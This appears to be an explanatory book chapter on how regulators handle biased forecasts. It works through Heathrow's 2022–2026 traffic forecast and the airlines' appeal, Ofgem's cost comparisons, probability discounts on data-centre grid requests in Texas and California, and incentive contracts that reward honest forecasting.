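If testing shows that a forecast is unreliable, the regulator still needs a number for its decision. It can correct the firm's model and use the new result, estimate the number from other firms' data, or make every firm plan from the same outside scenario. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority corrected Heathrow's model when it set the airport's price control for 2022 to 2026, and three airlines appealed against the resulting forecast.

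### Changing the airport's assumptions

The pandemic had made traffic unusually hard to predict. In December 2021, Heathrow expected 317.1m passengers over the five years, while its airlines expected 398.0m. With the same allowed revenue, the charge per passenger would have been about a quarter higher under Heathrow's forecast than under the airlines' forecast.

Heathrow produced its forecast with a four-part model. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) describes the model in *H7 Heathrow Airport Licence Modification Appeals* (2023), its ruling on the appeals over the price control known as H7. The first part estimated how much travel restrictions reduced traffic from each country. The second predicted demand from incomes and fares, and the third calculated how many passengers the available flights could carry. The fourth ran random simulations of faster and slower recoveries.

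The regulator made its first changes in October 2021. It reduced the skew towards bad outcomes in the airport's simulations and removed a rise in fares that the airport expected from the loss of business travellers. It also changed the assumptions about airlines' fleets and about whether airlines could afford to add flights as demand returned. Its forecast was 6.8% above the airport's. The regulator did not yet have a working copy of the model, so it had to ask the airport to make the changes.

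By June 2022 the regulator could run the model itself. It assumed a smaller lasting fall in business travel after the consultancy Skylark studied the question for it. The airport expected carbon costs to raise fares and cut demand by 1.5–4.0%, but the regulator assumed a smaller effect. It also replaced the airport's latest assumptions about the recovery, which it thought too pessimistic, with an earlier set. It then lowered its forecast for 2023 and 2024 because the economy looked weak, and raised it for 2025 and 2026 because Heathrow tends to withstand downturns better than other airports. The new forecast was 360.2m passengers.

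Heathrow objected that its runways could handle only about 82m passengers a year, fewer than the regulator's high scenario assumed. The Civil Aviation Authority replied that airlines can carry more people on the same number of flights by using larger aircraft or filling more seats. Heathrow handled 83.9m passengers in 2024, more than the limit it had claimed.

### Four steps to the final forecast

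Traffic recovered faster than the regulator had expected, so it updated its forecast before making its final decision in March 2023. The airport had revised its own model in December 2022 but had not supplied the new spreadsheets. The regulator therefore started from its June forecast and adjusted it in four steps.

| Millions of passengers | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
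| June forecast, before the allowance for shocks | 55.4 | 67.9 | 76.0 | 81.7 | 82.3 | 363.4 |
| Step 1: actual traffic and bookings | 61.6 | 74.4 | 80.6 | 82.2 | 82.9 | 381.7 |
| Step 2: economic outlook | 61.6 | 73.6 | 79.6 | 81.4 | 82.0 | 378.2 |
| Step 3: comparison with outside forecasts | 61.6 | 73.6 | 79.6 | 81.4 | 82.0 | 378.2 |
| Step 4: allowance for shocks | 61.6 | 73.0 | 78.9 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 375.5 |

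The regulator first replaced its forecast for 2022 with the actual figure, 61.6m. For 2023 it chose a range of 90% to 94% of 2019 traffic. It set the lower end at 90% because traffic in November and December 2022 had reached 89% of its level in the same months of 2019, and it expected further growth. It set the upper end at 94% because bookings for 2023 stood at 94% of their 2019 level. The midpoint, 92%, gave a forecast of 74.4m.

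That figure lies 80% of the way from the June forecast for 2023 to the June forecast for 2024. The regulator concluded that the recovery was running nine to eleven months early and moved the later years forward by the same proportion. For 2024, the calculation was

76.0m + 0.8 × (81.7m − 76.0m) = 80.6m.

In June 2022 the regulator treated bookings as the lower end of the likely range, because they were accelerating after travel restrictions ended. Nine months later, it treated them as the upper end of the range for 2023, because passengers had yet to make most of their bookings for the year and staff shortages might continue. If it had used bookings as the lower end again, its forecast for 2023 would have been at least 76m.

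The second step accounted for a worse economic outlook. The regulator compared the March and December 2022 forecasts of UK economic growth by the consultancy Oxford Economics. It used the 2008 recession to estimate how much weaker growth would reduce traffic at Heathrow, and subtracted 3.5m passengers from the total.

In the third step, the regulator compared its forecast with forecasts from six outside sources, including Airbus and the air traffic organisation Eurocontrol. These covered the UK, Europe or the world, so the regulator adjusted them for Heathrow's actual traffic and limited capacity. Its own forecast started near the top of their range and ended near the bottom, and the regulator left it unchanged. The airport's latest forecast was below the whole range.

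This check was less independent than it appeared from the number of sources, because most of the outside forecasts used economic predictions from Oxford Economics, as did the airport's model and the regulator's second step.

The fourth step reduced the forecast for 2023 to 2026 by 0.87%, a figure the regulator adopted from the airport. The reduction allowed for events such as volcanic eruptions, terrorism and strikes, which can cut traffic sharply. Nobody can predict when they will happen, but some are likely in any five-year period.

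### Three forecasts and the actual traffic

The airport and the airlines had also updated their forecasts by the time of the decision. The airport's December 2022 total was 29m higher than its forecast of a year earlier, but was still the lowest.

| Millions of passengers | Airport, December 2022 | Regulator, March 2023 | Airlines, August 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 60.7 | 61.6 (actual) | 65.0 |
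| 2023 | 66.6 | 73.0 | 80.4 |
| 2024 | 69.8 | 78.9 | 82.0 |
| 2025 | 73.4 | 80.7 | 83.6 |
| 2026 | 75.6 | 81.3 | 85.0 |
| Total | 346.1 | 375.5 | 396.0 |

The airport's forecast for 2023 is hard to defend even without hindsight. It put traffic at about 82% of the 2019 level, although traffic had just been at 89% for two months. A recession might have reduced demand, but the recovery would have had to reverse for the forecast to be right.

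Heathrow reported 79.2m passengers in 2023 and 83.9m in 2024. The regulator's forecasts for those years were too low by 8% and 6%, and the airport's by 16% and 17%. Forecasts from the airlines, which stood to benefit from a high forecast, were within about 2% in both years.

The airlines had done much worse for 2022. In December 2021 they forecast 72m passengers for that year, which was 17% too high, while the airport's forecast of 45.5m was 26% too low. In April 2022, with a few more months of data, the regulator forecast 54.9m, which was 11% too low. The airlines' later success may therefore owe more to a surprisingly strong recovery than to a better method, but it does show that a forecast can serve a party's interests and still be the most accurate one available.

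For 2022, the midpoint between the two sides' forecasts was 58.8m, which was closer to the actual figure than the regulator's own forecast. But a regulator that always used the midpoint would encourage both sides to exaggerate. If the airport lowered its forecast by 10m, the midpoint would fall by 5m, whatever evidence the airport had.

### The airlines' appeal

British Airways, Delta and Virgin Atlantic appealed to the CMA in April 2023. British Airways argued that the regulator's use of the airport's model was unfair and had produced a flawed forecast. The airlines thought the right figure was 392.5m. ch-aviation reported that British Airways put the cost of the error at £513m in extra passenger charges.

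The complaint about fairness arose from a dispute over access to the part of the model that predicted demand. The airport had given airlines a working version in the previous price control, but this time it refused, saying that the model contained commercially sensitive information and the airport's intellectual property. It threatened to seek an injunction if the regulator released the model. But it agreed to publish a version in which fixed numbers replaced the formulas, and it explained the model to the airlines in a series of calls.

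The airlines said they could not see from this version how the airport had turned its assumptions into results. The airport then offered a working copy to the airlines' outside advisers only. The airlines rejected the offer because they wanted some of their own staff, who knew the business best, to examine it as well. The airport's concern about sensitive information had some basis, because the parts of the model it had held back in the previous review contained individual airlines' plans for fleets and routes, which their competitors could have used.

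The airlines argued that there was no good reason for the model's forecast of such a slow return to 2019 traffic, and that the regulator's changes to the model were arbitrary. Their consultants, AlixPartners, proposed averaging the published forecasts of two industry bodies, the International Air Transport Association and Airports Council International, which gave 57.8m passengers for 2022.

The regulator replied that outside forecasts are more likely to be independent but do not describe Heathrow, and that it knew less about their methods. The airport's model covered local conditions, and the regulator understood it well. In response to the dispute, the regulator had also given the model less weight and consulted a wider range of forecasts. Skylark's *H7 Forecast Update Review*, an outside review, found the regulator's updated forecast reasonable.

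The Civil Aviation Authority also said that the consultants' figure for 2022, a simple average, was not significantly better than its own, which was nearly four months older. This understates how well the simple average did. It was off by 3.8m passengers, compared with 6.7m for the regulator's more elaborate method, although the extra months of data must explain part of the difference.

The CMA ruled in October 2023. As the CMA explains in its summary, the law required it to decide whether the regulator had made an error of fact, law or judgement, so it did not make a new forecast or choose the most accurate one. It found that the regulator's overall approach to forecasting was not wrong. Its order dismissed the airlines' challenge to the forecast, including the complaint about fairness, except on the choice of 0.87%.

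The CMA stressed how uncertain the recovery was and noted that the airlines' preferred total was less than 5% above the regulator's. A regulator can therefore win an appeal with a forecast that later proves too low, much as the US courts upheld forecasts that had been reasonable when utilities made them.

### Checking the 0.87%

The airlines objected that the allowance for shocks counted some risks twice, that it should not cover the whole of 2023, and that nobody had checked the airport's arithmetic. The CMA rejected the first two objections. It found little overlap with the risks elsewhere in the forecast, and said that a forecast for 2023 based on bookings was still exposed to shocks. But it agreed that the regulator had adopted the airport's figure without properly verifying it, and ordered the regulator to reconsider the figure.

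The airport had calculated the loss from each past shock by comparing actual traffic with an estimate of what traffic would otherwise have been. The estimate for each affected month was the average traffic in the same calendar month before and after the shock. For example, if 5.0m people used the airport in the April before a volcanic eruption and 5.4m in the April after it, the estimate for the affected April is 5.2m. If only 4.6m came, the airport lost 0.6m passengers because of the eruption. The allowance is the average of such losses over many years, including years without shocks.

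The Civil Aviation Authority reviewed the start and end dates of each shock and this method of estimating lost traffic. In March 2024 it reported that it could reproduce the 0.87% figure. Choosing the dates required much judgement, but it considered the airport's choices reasonable. The allowance was smaller than in the previous price control because fewer shocks had occurred since 2014.

The airlines pointed out that the 1991 Gulf War coincided with a recession, so the calculation of traffic lost to the war included some that the airport would have lost to the weak economy anyway. They also argued that passengers whose flights are cancelled often travel later. In the example, if 0.2m of the missing passengers flew in May, the true loss would be 0.4m.

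In July 2024 the Civil Aviation Authority kept the figure. It found that 1991 was the only year in which a shock coincided with a fall in UK output, and it had no evidence that traffic rebounds above its normal level after a shock. Recessions therefore did not distort the calculation throughout, although even one such year can push up an average. A closer study might still find a rebound.

The allowance removed 2.7m passengers from the total, which raised the charge by only about 0.7%, or 18p on a charge of £25. The regulator had given reasons for its judgements on bookings, economic growth and the speed of the recovery, where the uncertainty was much larger, but it lost on the one number it had taken from the airport without checking.

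### Correcting a model or building another

The firm's model is a practical starting point because it already contains the local detail, and the regulator can change one assumption at a time to see how much each matters. The two sides then disagree about particular questions, such as how many business travellers will return, and outsiders can provide evidence on these. Building a new model would take longer and would probably still need the firm's data.

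But the regulator can correct only the problems it finds. In the earlier example of ten inputs, each 2% too high, a regulator that corrected four would still get a result about 13% too high (1.02⁶ ≈ 1.13). A firm that expects this may put obvious exaggerations in a few inputs for the regulator to remove, and keep the less obvious ones in the others.

Heathrow's traffic forecasts fit this pattern. The regulator changed many of the airport's assumptions, but the regulator's forecasts were still too low. This doesn't prove that the regulator inherited the airport's bias, since the average of two industry forecasts was also too low for 2022, and the regulator made several cautious choices of its own, including the range for 2023.

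A separate model helps most when its errors are independent of the firm's, as the weighting formula assumed. A corrected version of the firm's model provides little of this benefit because it keeps most of the firm's formulas and data. Even a rough outside forecast can therefore improve the estimate if the regulator gives it some weight. In the third step for Heathrow, the outside forecasts were only a check and did not change the number.

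The dispute over access also made the airlines less useful as critics. A regulator that plans to use a firm's model can settle the terms of access before the firm submits it. For example, it could remove competitors' data and let a few named employees of the other side run the rest of the model. If the firm refuses, the regulator can give the model less weight, as the Civil Aviation Authority did.

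### Comparing similar companies

Heathrow has no close equivalent in Britain, but many other regulated firms do. Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, compares companies that do the same job in different regions. It fits a statistical formula relating their costs to factors that should affect them, such as network length and number of customers, and uses the formula to estimate how much each company should need to spend.

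Suppose five gas networks submit the forecasts below. The regulator ranks them by the ratio of forecast to estimated cost and asks each company to match the second most efficient, company B. Each allowance is therefore 95% of the formula's estimate.

| Company | Its own forecast | Formula's estimate | Ratio | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £72m | £80m | 0.90 | £76m |
| B | £95m | £100m | 0.95 | £95m |
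| C | £150m | £150m | 1.00 | £142.5m |
| D | £210m | £200m | 1.05 | £190m |
| E | £330m | £300m | 1.10 | £285m |

Company E gets £45m less than it asked for. In a large group, it would recover little of this by submitting a higher forecast, because the formula depends mainly on what other companies spend or expect to spend. This weakens E's incentive to overstate its costs without requiring the regulator to find out which of its inputs are inflated.

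However, the comparison, like an industry average of past errors, cannot reveal a bias that all the companies share. If each raised its forecast by 10%, the formula's estimates would also rise by 10%. Company E would appear as inefficient as before, but its allowance would rise to £313.5m. Companies under common ownership may also use the same budgeting methods, so eight networks with four owners provide less evidence than eight separately owned companies.

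The regulator can base the formula on audited past spending instead, but past spending doesn't cover new kinds of work, and using it can discourage savings through the ratchet effect. Prices from competitive tenders or from other countries can help expose a bias that the whole industry shares.

The formula can also make a company look wasteful when its job is just harder. Company E may serve a crowded city where digging up a street costs twice as much as elsewhere. If the regulator adds a variable for city streets, E's estimate rises. E will therefore propose that variable, and each of the other companies will propose one that favours its own region. With enough variables and only five companies, the formula would match every forecast exactly, and none would look too high.

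Only three companies own Great Britain's onshore electricity transmission network, which is too few for a reliable formula for predicting costs. The regulator therefore has to rely more on examining individual projects and comparing unit costs, such as the price of a transformer.

### What Ofgem's cuts measure

In December 2025, Ofgem decided how much gas networks and electricity transmission companies could spend over the five years from April 2026. It allowed 85% of the baseline spending they had requested, up from 74% in its draft. Baseline spending is the amount a company can count on from the start.

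The companies wrote their plans before Ofgem published its draft, and a regulator can raise its allowance between draft and final decision because it has received better evidence or corrected its own mistakes. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the companies had inflated their plans by 15%, or that they were exaggerating less by the time of the final decision.

The ratio also combines cuts made for different reasons. Suppose a company asks for £100m and receives £85m. The regulator may have left out £6m for a project it will reconsider when the need is clearer, and £4m for work that the company needs but described poorly. It may have subtracted another £3m as an efficiency target, even though the company forecast its likely costs honestly. Only the remaining £2m would then be shading.

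Conversely, a regulator that approves 100% of a request may have missed padding in it. And if companies expect a cut of about 15%, they can pad their next plans to offset it, as the arithmetic of flat cuts showed. To measure shading, the regulator would need to separate the reasons for each cut and later compare the forecasts with what the same work cost.

### One scenario for every company

Cost comparisons work best when companies plan for the same demand. If one electricity network expects twice as many electric cars per household as its neighbour, its higher spending could reflect either that forecast or inefficiency. A common scenario rules out the forecast as an explanation. It also takes the choice of forecast away from companies that would earn a return on additional cables and substations.

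In January 2026, the National Energy System Operator, a public body that plans Britain's energy system, published regional pathways for electricity demand. Local electricity network companies are to use them in their plans for the next price control, which starts in 2028. The arrangements include independent checks of how the companies apply the pathways.

An error in a common scenario affects every company's forecast at once. Suppose six networks of equal size make separate forecasts, each with a typical error of 10%. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the forecast of total demand typically misses by about 4%. If all six use one scenario with the same typical error, the total typically misses by 10%. In practice, the advantage of separate forecasts is smaller, because companies often rely, as most of the western US utilities did, on outside economic predictions that can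 all be wrong at once.

Whoever writes the scenario may also be biased, even without a profit motive. A public body responsible for preparing the network for new demand may worry more about shortages than about unused cables. Publishing a range of pathways shows the uncertainty, but it again lets companies choose a forecast unless the regulator specifies which pathway to use.

Companies also keep some discretion when they convert a pathway into spending. Suppose the pathway for a region includes 100,000 more electric cars. If the company assumes each car adds 1 kilowatt to peak demand, it must plan for another 100 megawatts. If it assumes 1.5 kilowatts, because it expects more drivers to charge in the early evening, it must plan for 150 megawatts.

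Where the cars charge also matters. Suppose the region has ten substations, each with room for another 10 megawatts. If 100 megawatts of new demand spreads evenly, none of them needs an upgrade. If the company assumes that half of it will arrive at two substations, each of those must handle 25 megawatts and needs new equipment, even though the regional total still matches the pathway. An independent reviewer who looked only at the total would miss this. The reviewer also has to compare the assumptions about charging times and locations with meter readings and with what neighbouring companies assume.

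## Discounting data-centre demand by its chance of being built

Demand from data centres is harder to predict than demand from electric cars. A regional scenario can be fairly accurate about 100,000 electric cars because individual drivers' choices average out, but a single data centre may request several hundred megawatts (MW), and one megawatt supplies about 250 Texas homes at peak demand. US utilities now include proposed data centres in the demand forecasts they give to regulators and grid operators, even though many will never be built.

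Data centres account for about 55% of the demand growth in US utilities' five-year forecasts, according to Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025*. The consultancy thinks the forecasts overstate data-centre growth by roughly 25 gigawatts. It based this figure on market analysts' reports, so the figure is a difference between two sets of predictions rather than a measured error.

### Two separate incentives

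A developer gains from applying early for a grid connection, because a place in the queue is cheap and may become valuable. In Texas, a company only had to fill in an information form to join, according to Texas Public Radio's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* (2026). Suppose a place is worth $30m to a developer if it builds, and the developer sees a 2% chance of building. The place is then worth $600,000 on average, so it makes sense to apply at any cost below that. The utility receives an honest request for a data centre that will probably never be built.

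A developer may also file one project with several utilities and build wherever it can connect first. If it asks three utilities for 500 MW each, their forecasts together contain 1,500 MW for a 500 MW project. Even if the developer is certain to build, the average chance for each site is one in three. A utility that doesn't know about the other two requests may put the chance for its own site near 100%.

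The utility has a different motive. It earns a return on the lines and substations it builds, so a long list of requests supports a bigger construction plan. It can pass on the developers' requests without asking hard questions, so it doesn't have to invent any demand. Investors also like growth. In July 2026 CenterPoint, a Texas utility, said with its quarterly results that it expected demand to grow 50% by the end of 2029, largely because of data centres (Walton 2026, *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection*).

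The two incentives need different remedies. Charging developers for a place in the queue removes weak requests, but the utility can still be too optimistic about the rest. A regulator that questions the utility's optimism doesn't stop developers from filing more requests.

### From requested megawatts to expected load

A planner can discount each project separately and add up the results:

expected load = sum over all projects of (requested megawatts × chance of completion × share of capacity used)

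The planner estimates each project's chance of completion from the record of earlier projects at the same stage. It counts only part of the power each data centre reserves, because data centres usually draw less than they reserve. It also moves each start date back by the usual delay, which is one year in this example.

| Project | Stage | Requested | Chance of completion | Share used | Expected load | Requested start | Likely start |
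|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Signed agreement | 200 MW | 80% | 60% | 96 MW | 2028 | 2029 |
| B | Application | 500 MW | 40% | 60% | 120 MW | 2029 | 2030 |
| C | Inquiry | 1,000 MW | 5% | 60% | 30 MW | 2030 | 2031 |

The developers have asked for 1,700 MW by 2030. The planner expects 96 + 120 = 216 MW in that year and 246 MW from 2031.

No combination of these projects would use 246 MW. If their chances are independent, the most likely outcome is that only A opens and uses 120 MW, which has a probability of about 46%. The average is more useful for a state with hundreds of requests, but those projects can still fail together, because a fall in AI spending or a shortage of power stations would affect most of them. The consultancy Ascend Analytics expects more than 80% of the new large loads seeking a connection in Texas to have no matching generation by 2030 (Wilden, 2026, *Texas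 hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth*).

### The Texas discount of 2025

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state. Before 2024, its forecasts counted new large customers only if they had signed contracts. Following a 2023 law, the state's utility commission approved rules in January 2025 that require ERCOT to also accept a letter in which an officer of the utility vouches for the demand.

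*Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes*, by ERCOT executives Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel (2025), shows how much utilities' forecasts grew in a year. In 2024, utilities reported 92 loads for 2030 that were backed by letters. In 2025 they reported 281, and their forecast of data-centre growth by 2030 rose from 29.6 GW to 78.0 GW. Better reporting explains some of the rise, since 17 utilities responded in 2025 and only seven in 2024. The utilities' forecast of total demand in 2031 reached 218 GW, about two and a half times the record of 85.5 GW set in August 2023.

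ERCOT then compared earlier requests with what had happened. Data centres due to open between 2022 and 2024 used 49.8% of the power they had requested, so ERCOT counted 49.8% of each new data centre's request. By February 2025, 55.4% of the load that officers had promised by letter for 2024 was in service, so ERCOT counted 55.4% of load backed by such letters. Large loads had opened about 220 days late on average, and ERCOT delayed the start dates of all forecast large loads by 180 days.

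ERCOT applied both percentage cuts to a data centre backed only by a letter, which left 0.498 × 0.554 = 27.6% of its request. But ERCOT's discount varied by purpose. The table shows how much it counted of each 100 MW a data centre requested.

| Forecast | Signed contract | Officer's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities' own | 100 | 100 |
| ERCOT's adjusted forecast | 49.8 | 27.6 |
| ERCOT's transmission plan | 100 | 27.6 |
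| ERCOT's forecast of its own fee income | 49.8 | 10.0 |

The commission approved the version for the transmission plan, which also left out the 180-day delay. That version reduced the 2031 total to between 150 and 156 GW, according to ERCOT's *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025). A month later, ERCOT's *2025 RTP Assumptions* (2025) gave a total of about 159 GW.

ERCOT discounted load backed by letters much more heavily when its own income depended on the forecast. It charges a fee on electricity, so its budget suffers if demand falls short. For the fee forecast, shown in the last row of the table, it counted only 20% of that load, before the data-centre cut, and assumed a delay of a full year. Vegas and colleagues call this a conservative basis for funding, so it isn't ERCOT's best guess.

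The 55.4% figure has its own weaknesses. A project due in November 2024 that opened the following May counted as missing in February, although it was only late. ERCOT then applied the 180-day delay as well, so it may have penalised lateness twice. If some of the loads behind the 55.4% were data centres that used less than they had requested, the two percentage cuts also overlap. These problems would make the discount too harsh. But it could also be too lenient, because the projects in the sample joined the queue before the rush, and a larger share of the newer requests may be speculative.

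### The 368 GW forecast

In April 2026, to comply with new state requirements, ERCOT published a preliminary forecast of 367.79 GW of demand by 2032, more than four times the record. ERCOT (2026) warned at the time that it believed the figure was "higher than expected future load growth". Its own base forecast for 2032 was about 111 GW, according to Reuters' *ERCOT sees surge in power demand by 2030s amid data center growth* (2026). The other 256 GW came from large and medium-sized loads that utilities had reported. Texas Scorecard reported that one utility, Oncor, submitted almost 110 GW of large loads, more than the whole Texas grid has ever supplied at once.

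Most requests were at a very early stage. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* cites ERCOT figures showing that large customers had requested 445.8 GW through 2033. ERCOT had received no studies for 321 GW of this, and large loads already in operation used 5.9 GW.

The commission told ERCOT to draft a more reasonable forecast, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Can Texas' power grid handle the meteoric rise of AI data centers?* In May, ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered two methods. The first was to apply a new completion rate, based on how many of the computing loads due by March 2026 had started. The second was to count the loads in Batch Zero, ERCOT's first joint study of connection requests of 75 MW or more. ERCOT preferred Batch Zero because the industry had examined its entry criteria more closely and because the study would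 lead to a transmission plan.

The commission agreed in June and told ERCOT to use the "base load", the most advanced group of projects in Batch Zero (ERCOT, 2026). This replaced the discount with a threshold. In the three-project example, a planner who counted A in full and ignored B and C would forecast 200 MW. That is fairly close to the expected 246 MW, but only because the overestimate for A roughly offsets the underestimate for B and C.

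A threshold is easier to enforce than a percentage, because a regulator can check whether a contract exists but not whether a project's chance of being built is 40% or 60%. However, a threshold gives developers a strong reason to do just enough to meet it. Many of Batch Zero's criteria relied on attestations, in which the developer declares that it has, for example, ordered equipment or hired a contractor. An attestation is only slightly better evidence than a utility officer's letter, although a false attestation may have legal consequences.

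In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centres in the queue. ERCOT (2026) told the commission that it would check whether each project met the criteria, inspect some sites, and disqualify projects that failed or whose developers did not reply. Its examples of supporting evidence included purchase orders, signed contracts and bank statements. Developers had already asked for 41 exceptions to the criteria, including 21 to the requirement for a completed connection study.

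The audit also delayed the new forecast. ERCOT sent utilities provisional classifications on September 3 and plans to report its findings on December 10. In July its chief executive, Pablo Vegas, told state senators that demand would reach roughly 175 GW by 2032, according to KERA News' *ERCOT* (2026). That is less than half the April figure.

### California's odds for each stage

California Energy Commission staff collected 23,278 MW of data-centre requests from seven utilities and assigned a chance of completion to each stage, according to the commission's *Supporting Document for the 2025 IEPR Forecast* (2026). They used one set of chances for statewide planning and a higher set for local networks.

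| Stage | Requested | Chance, statewide | Chance, local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed agreement | 5,086 MW | 70% | 100% |
| Active application | 9,587 MW | 33% | 50% |
| Inquiry | 8,604 MW | 0% | 10% |

Staff also assume that a finished data centre will use 67% of the capacity it requested. For active applications, the statewide calculation is therefore

9,587 MW × 67% × 33% = 2,120 MW.

Staff also corrected implausible start dates. Some applicants without a signed agreement claimed they would start in 2025, and staff moved those dates to 2028. Where a project has no usable schedule, the forecast assumes it takes seven years to reach full load. By 2040, new data centres add 4,855 MW to the statewide forecast, or 21% of what developers requested.

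The main exception is Silicon Valley Power, which serves many technology companies. Staff count its requests at 100%, because when one project there drops out, another soon replaces it. This makes sense for the utility's total, even though some projects will fail. Elsewhere, the method discounts current requests but leaves out future ones, which is largely why the California forecast levels off after the mid-2030s.

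California's percentages have a weaker basis than the Texas ones. ERCOT measured its rates from completed and missing projects, while the California Energy Commission set its percentages after discussing past completions with utilities. A utility that wants to build more therefore helps choose its own discount. The 67% comes from one utility's experience and is the top of the range it observed. But the two states' results are similar. For a 100 MW data centre with a signed agreement, California's statewide method gives 47 MW and ERCOT's adjusted forecast gives 50 MW. For one without an agreement, California's method gives 22 MW at the application stage, and ERCOT's gives 28 MW if an officer has vouched for it.

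### Who pays for the adjustment at PJM

PJM, which runs the grid in the mid-Atlantic states and part of the Midwest, starts with its own forecast. Utilities can then ask it to add large customers that its model would miss, and PJM decides how much of each request to accept. These load adjustments are contentious because PJM uses the forecast to decide how much generating capacity to buy in its auctions. If one utility overstates its data-centre demand, customers of other utilities share the cost.

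PJM's independent market monitor estimated in 2025 that existing and expected data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost of the auction for 2025–26. Much of that demand is real, so the figure does not measure the cost of exaggeration. The dispute is about how certain a project must be before everybody pays for the capacity to supply it. Critics want PJM to count only projects with a financial commitment. The argument for counting more projects is that new power stations take years to build, so capacity that PJM buys only after a data centre is certain may come too late.

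### Making developers pay to be counted

A developer knows better than anyone how likely it is to build, and a deposit gives it a reason to act on that knowledge. Suppose a place in the queue is worth $30m to a developer that builds, and a developer that doesn't build forfeits $10m. With a chance p of building, it gains from applying if

p × $30m > (1 − p) × $10m,

which means that p must be above 25%. A deposit of $30m raises the cut-off to 50%. A deposit that the developer gets back when it withdraws costs it only the interest, so it reveals much less.

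A minimum bill discourages developers from requesting more capacity than they need. If a customer must pay for at least 80% of its requested capacity, even if it uses less, a developer that expects to use 60 MW can request up to 75 MW without paying for unused power. If it requests 100 MW, it pays for 20 MW that it doesn't expect to need. An exit fee similarly discourages developers from overstating how long they will stay. A company that expects to stay for 15 years can accept the fee at little cost, but one that may leave after three years will hesitate.

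Ohio offers some evidence that such terms work. In July 2025 the state's utility commission approved a minimum bill and an exit fee for AEP Ohio, a utility in the PJM region. New large data centres must pay for at least 85% of the electricity they say they need, for up to 12 years. AEP Ohio's count of proposed data centres fell from about 30 GW before the change to about 13 GW afterwards. Some of the projects that dropped out were probably speculative, but serious developers may also have moved to states with easier terms.

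Financial tests also favour rich developers over serious ones. A large technology company can risk $10m on a site it will probably abandon, while a smaller firm with a sound project may be unable to borrow the money. Even a developer that intends to build can fail to get a power supply. The sister company AEP Texas asks for proof of financial commitment, advance payment for construction and disclosure of overlapping requests, but it still has 41 GW of contracted additions through 2030, according to Data Center Frontier. That is almost half the Texas grid's record demand, and the company says the timing depends on the resources available.

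### Whether discounting improved the forecasts

The early results from Texas favour discounting. In spring 2025 the utilities forecast a peak of 94 GW for that year, but demand stayed below the 2023 record of 85.5 GW. They also forecast 109 GW for 2026, according to figures presented by Vegas and colleagues. That was about 19% above the highest demand recorded by late July 2026, which KERA News reported as 91.3 GW. ERCOT's base forecast for 2026, which left out the new loads that utilities had reported, was 98.1 GW, according to Reuters, or about 7% above that level. But ERCOT published its forecast a year later, which gave it an advantage.

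These are short-range forecasts, and weather affects each summer's peak. They suggest the utilities' submissions were too high, but not that 49.8% or 55.4% was the right discount. Most of the disputed data centres are due later, so the 2032 forecast can't be properly tested for years.

Batch Zero will be even harder to judge by its results. Mondaq's *PUCT Approves “Batch Zero” Framework* (2026) explains that a large load ERCOT excludes may not connect until ERCOT has studied it in a later batch. If ERCOT leaves a serious project out of both the forecast and the grid, demand will match the forecast and the mistake won't show in the figures.

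If ERCOT discounts a project too heavily and delays its connection, the developer has to wait and Texas loses the investment. If ERCOT discounts it too heavily but still lets it connect, the grid may run short of power. If it discounts too little, other customers may pay for lines that nobody uses.

Because these costs differ, the best amount to build may differ from the expected load. Suppose each unused megawatt costs customers $1m and each missing megawatt costs them $3m. A planner should then add capacity as long as the chance of needing it is above 25%. In the three-project example, demand has about a 35% chance of reaching 420 MW, the amount A and B would use together, and a 5% chance of going higher, so the planner should build 420 MW even though the expected load is 246 MW. If unused and missing megawatts cost the same, the cut-off would be 50% and the planner should build only 120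 MW.

A planner who raised the forecast itself to 420 MW would hide this margin, and the next official to use the number might add another. California keeps the margin visible by publishing both sets of probabilities. It uses the higher set for local networks, where one unexpected data centre can overload the equipment. The higher probabilities raise the forecast of new demand in 2040 from 4,855 MW to 7,381 MW.

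## Paying firms to forecast accurately and correcting for errors afterwards

Deposits and minimum bills make it expensive for a developer to request power that it doesn't expect to use. A regulator can also set a firm's payments so that the firm earns the most by submitting the forecast it believes. Or the regulator can adjust prices for the error once the outcome is known, which reduces what the firm gains from shading its forecast.

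### A menu of contracts

Ofgem tried to make honest forecasts profitable with its information quality incentive. Each energy network company submitted a forecast of its costs, which determined its allowance, a side payment, and its share of any saving or overspend. Economists call this a menu of contracts, because a company chooses its terms by choosing its forecast.

Suppose that the baseline, Ofgem's own estimate of efficient costs, is £100m. The company forecasts F and later spends A, both in millions of pounds. Its allowance is 75 + 0.25F, a weighted average of the baseline and the forecast. It keeps a share s of any difference between the allowance and its spending, and s falls by s1 for each £1m that it adds to its forecast. If I(F) is the side payment, the company's total gain is

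s × (75 + 0.25F − A) + I(F).

Without the side payment, a company would gain by exaggerating its forecast, because a higher forecast brings a higher allowance. The CMA's *British Gas Trading Limited*, a 2015 ruling on an appeal over electricity distribution prices, gives the example of a company that expects to spend exactly the baseline. That company would gain 3.4% of the baseline by forecasting 30% more.

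The side payment has to cancel that temptation. When the company raises F by £1m, its allowance rises by £0.25m, which is worth 0.25 × s. Its share of the gap between allowance and spending falls, which costs it s1 × (75 + 0.25F − A). The side payment also changes, by an amount I′(F). Honesty is the best policy if these effects add up to zero when F equals A, so the regulator sets

I′(F) = s1 × (75 − 0.75F) − 0.25 × s.

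The company's gain from adding another £1m to its forecast is then

0.25 × s − s1 × (75 + 0.25F − A) + I′(F) = s1 × (A − F).

The company's payoff rises with its forecast F until F reaches the true cost A, then falls, so the company does best at F = A. Any other forecast earns it (s1 ÷ 2) × (F − A)² less than an accurate one. If the company is unsure of its costs and doesn't mind risk, it should submit its average expected cost, because that minimises the expected squared error.

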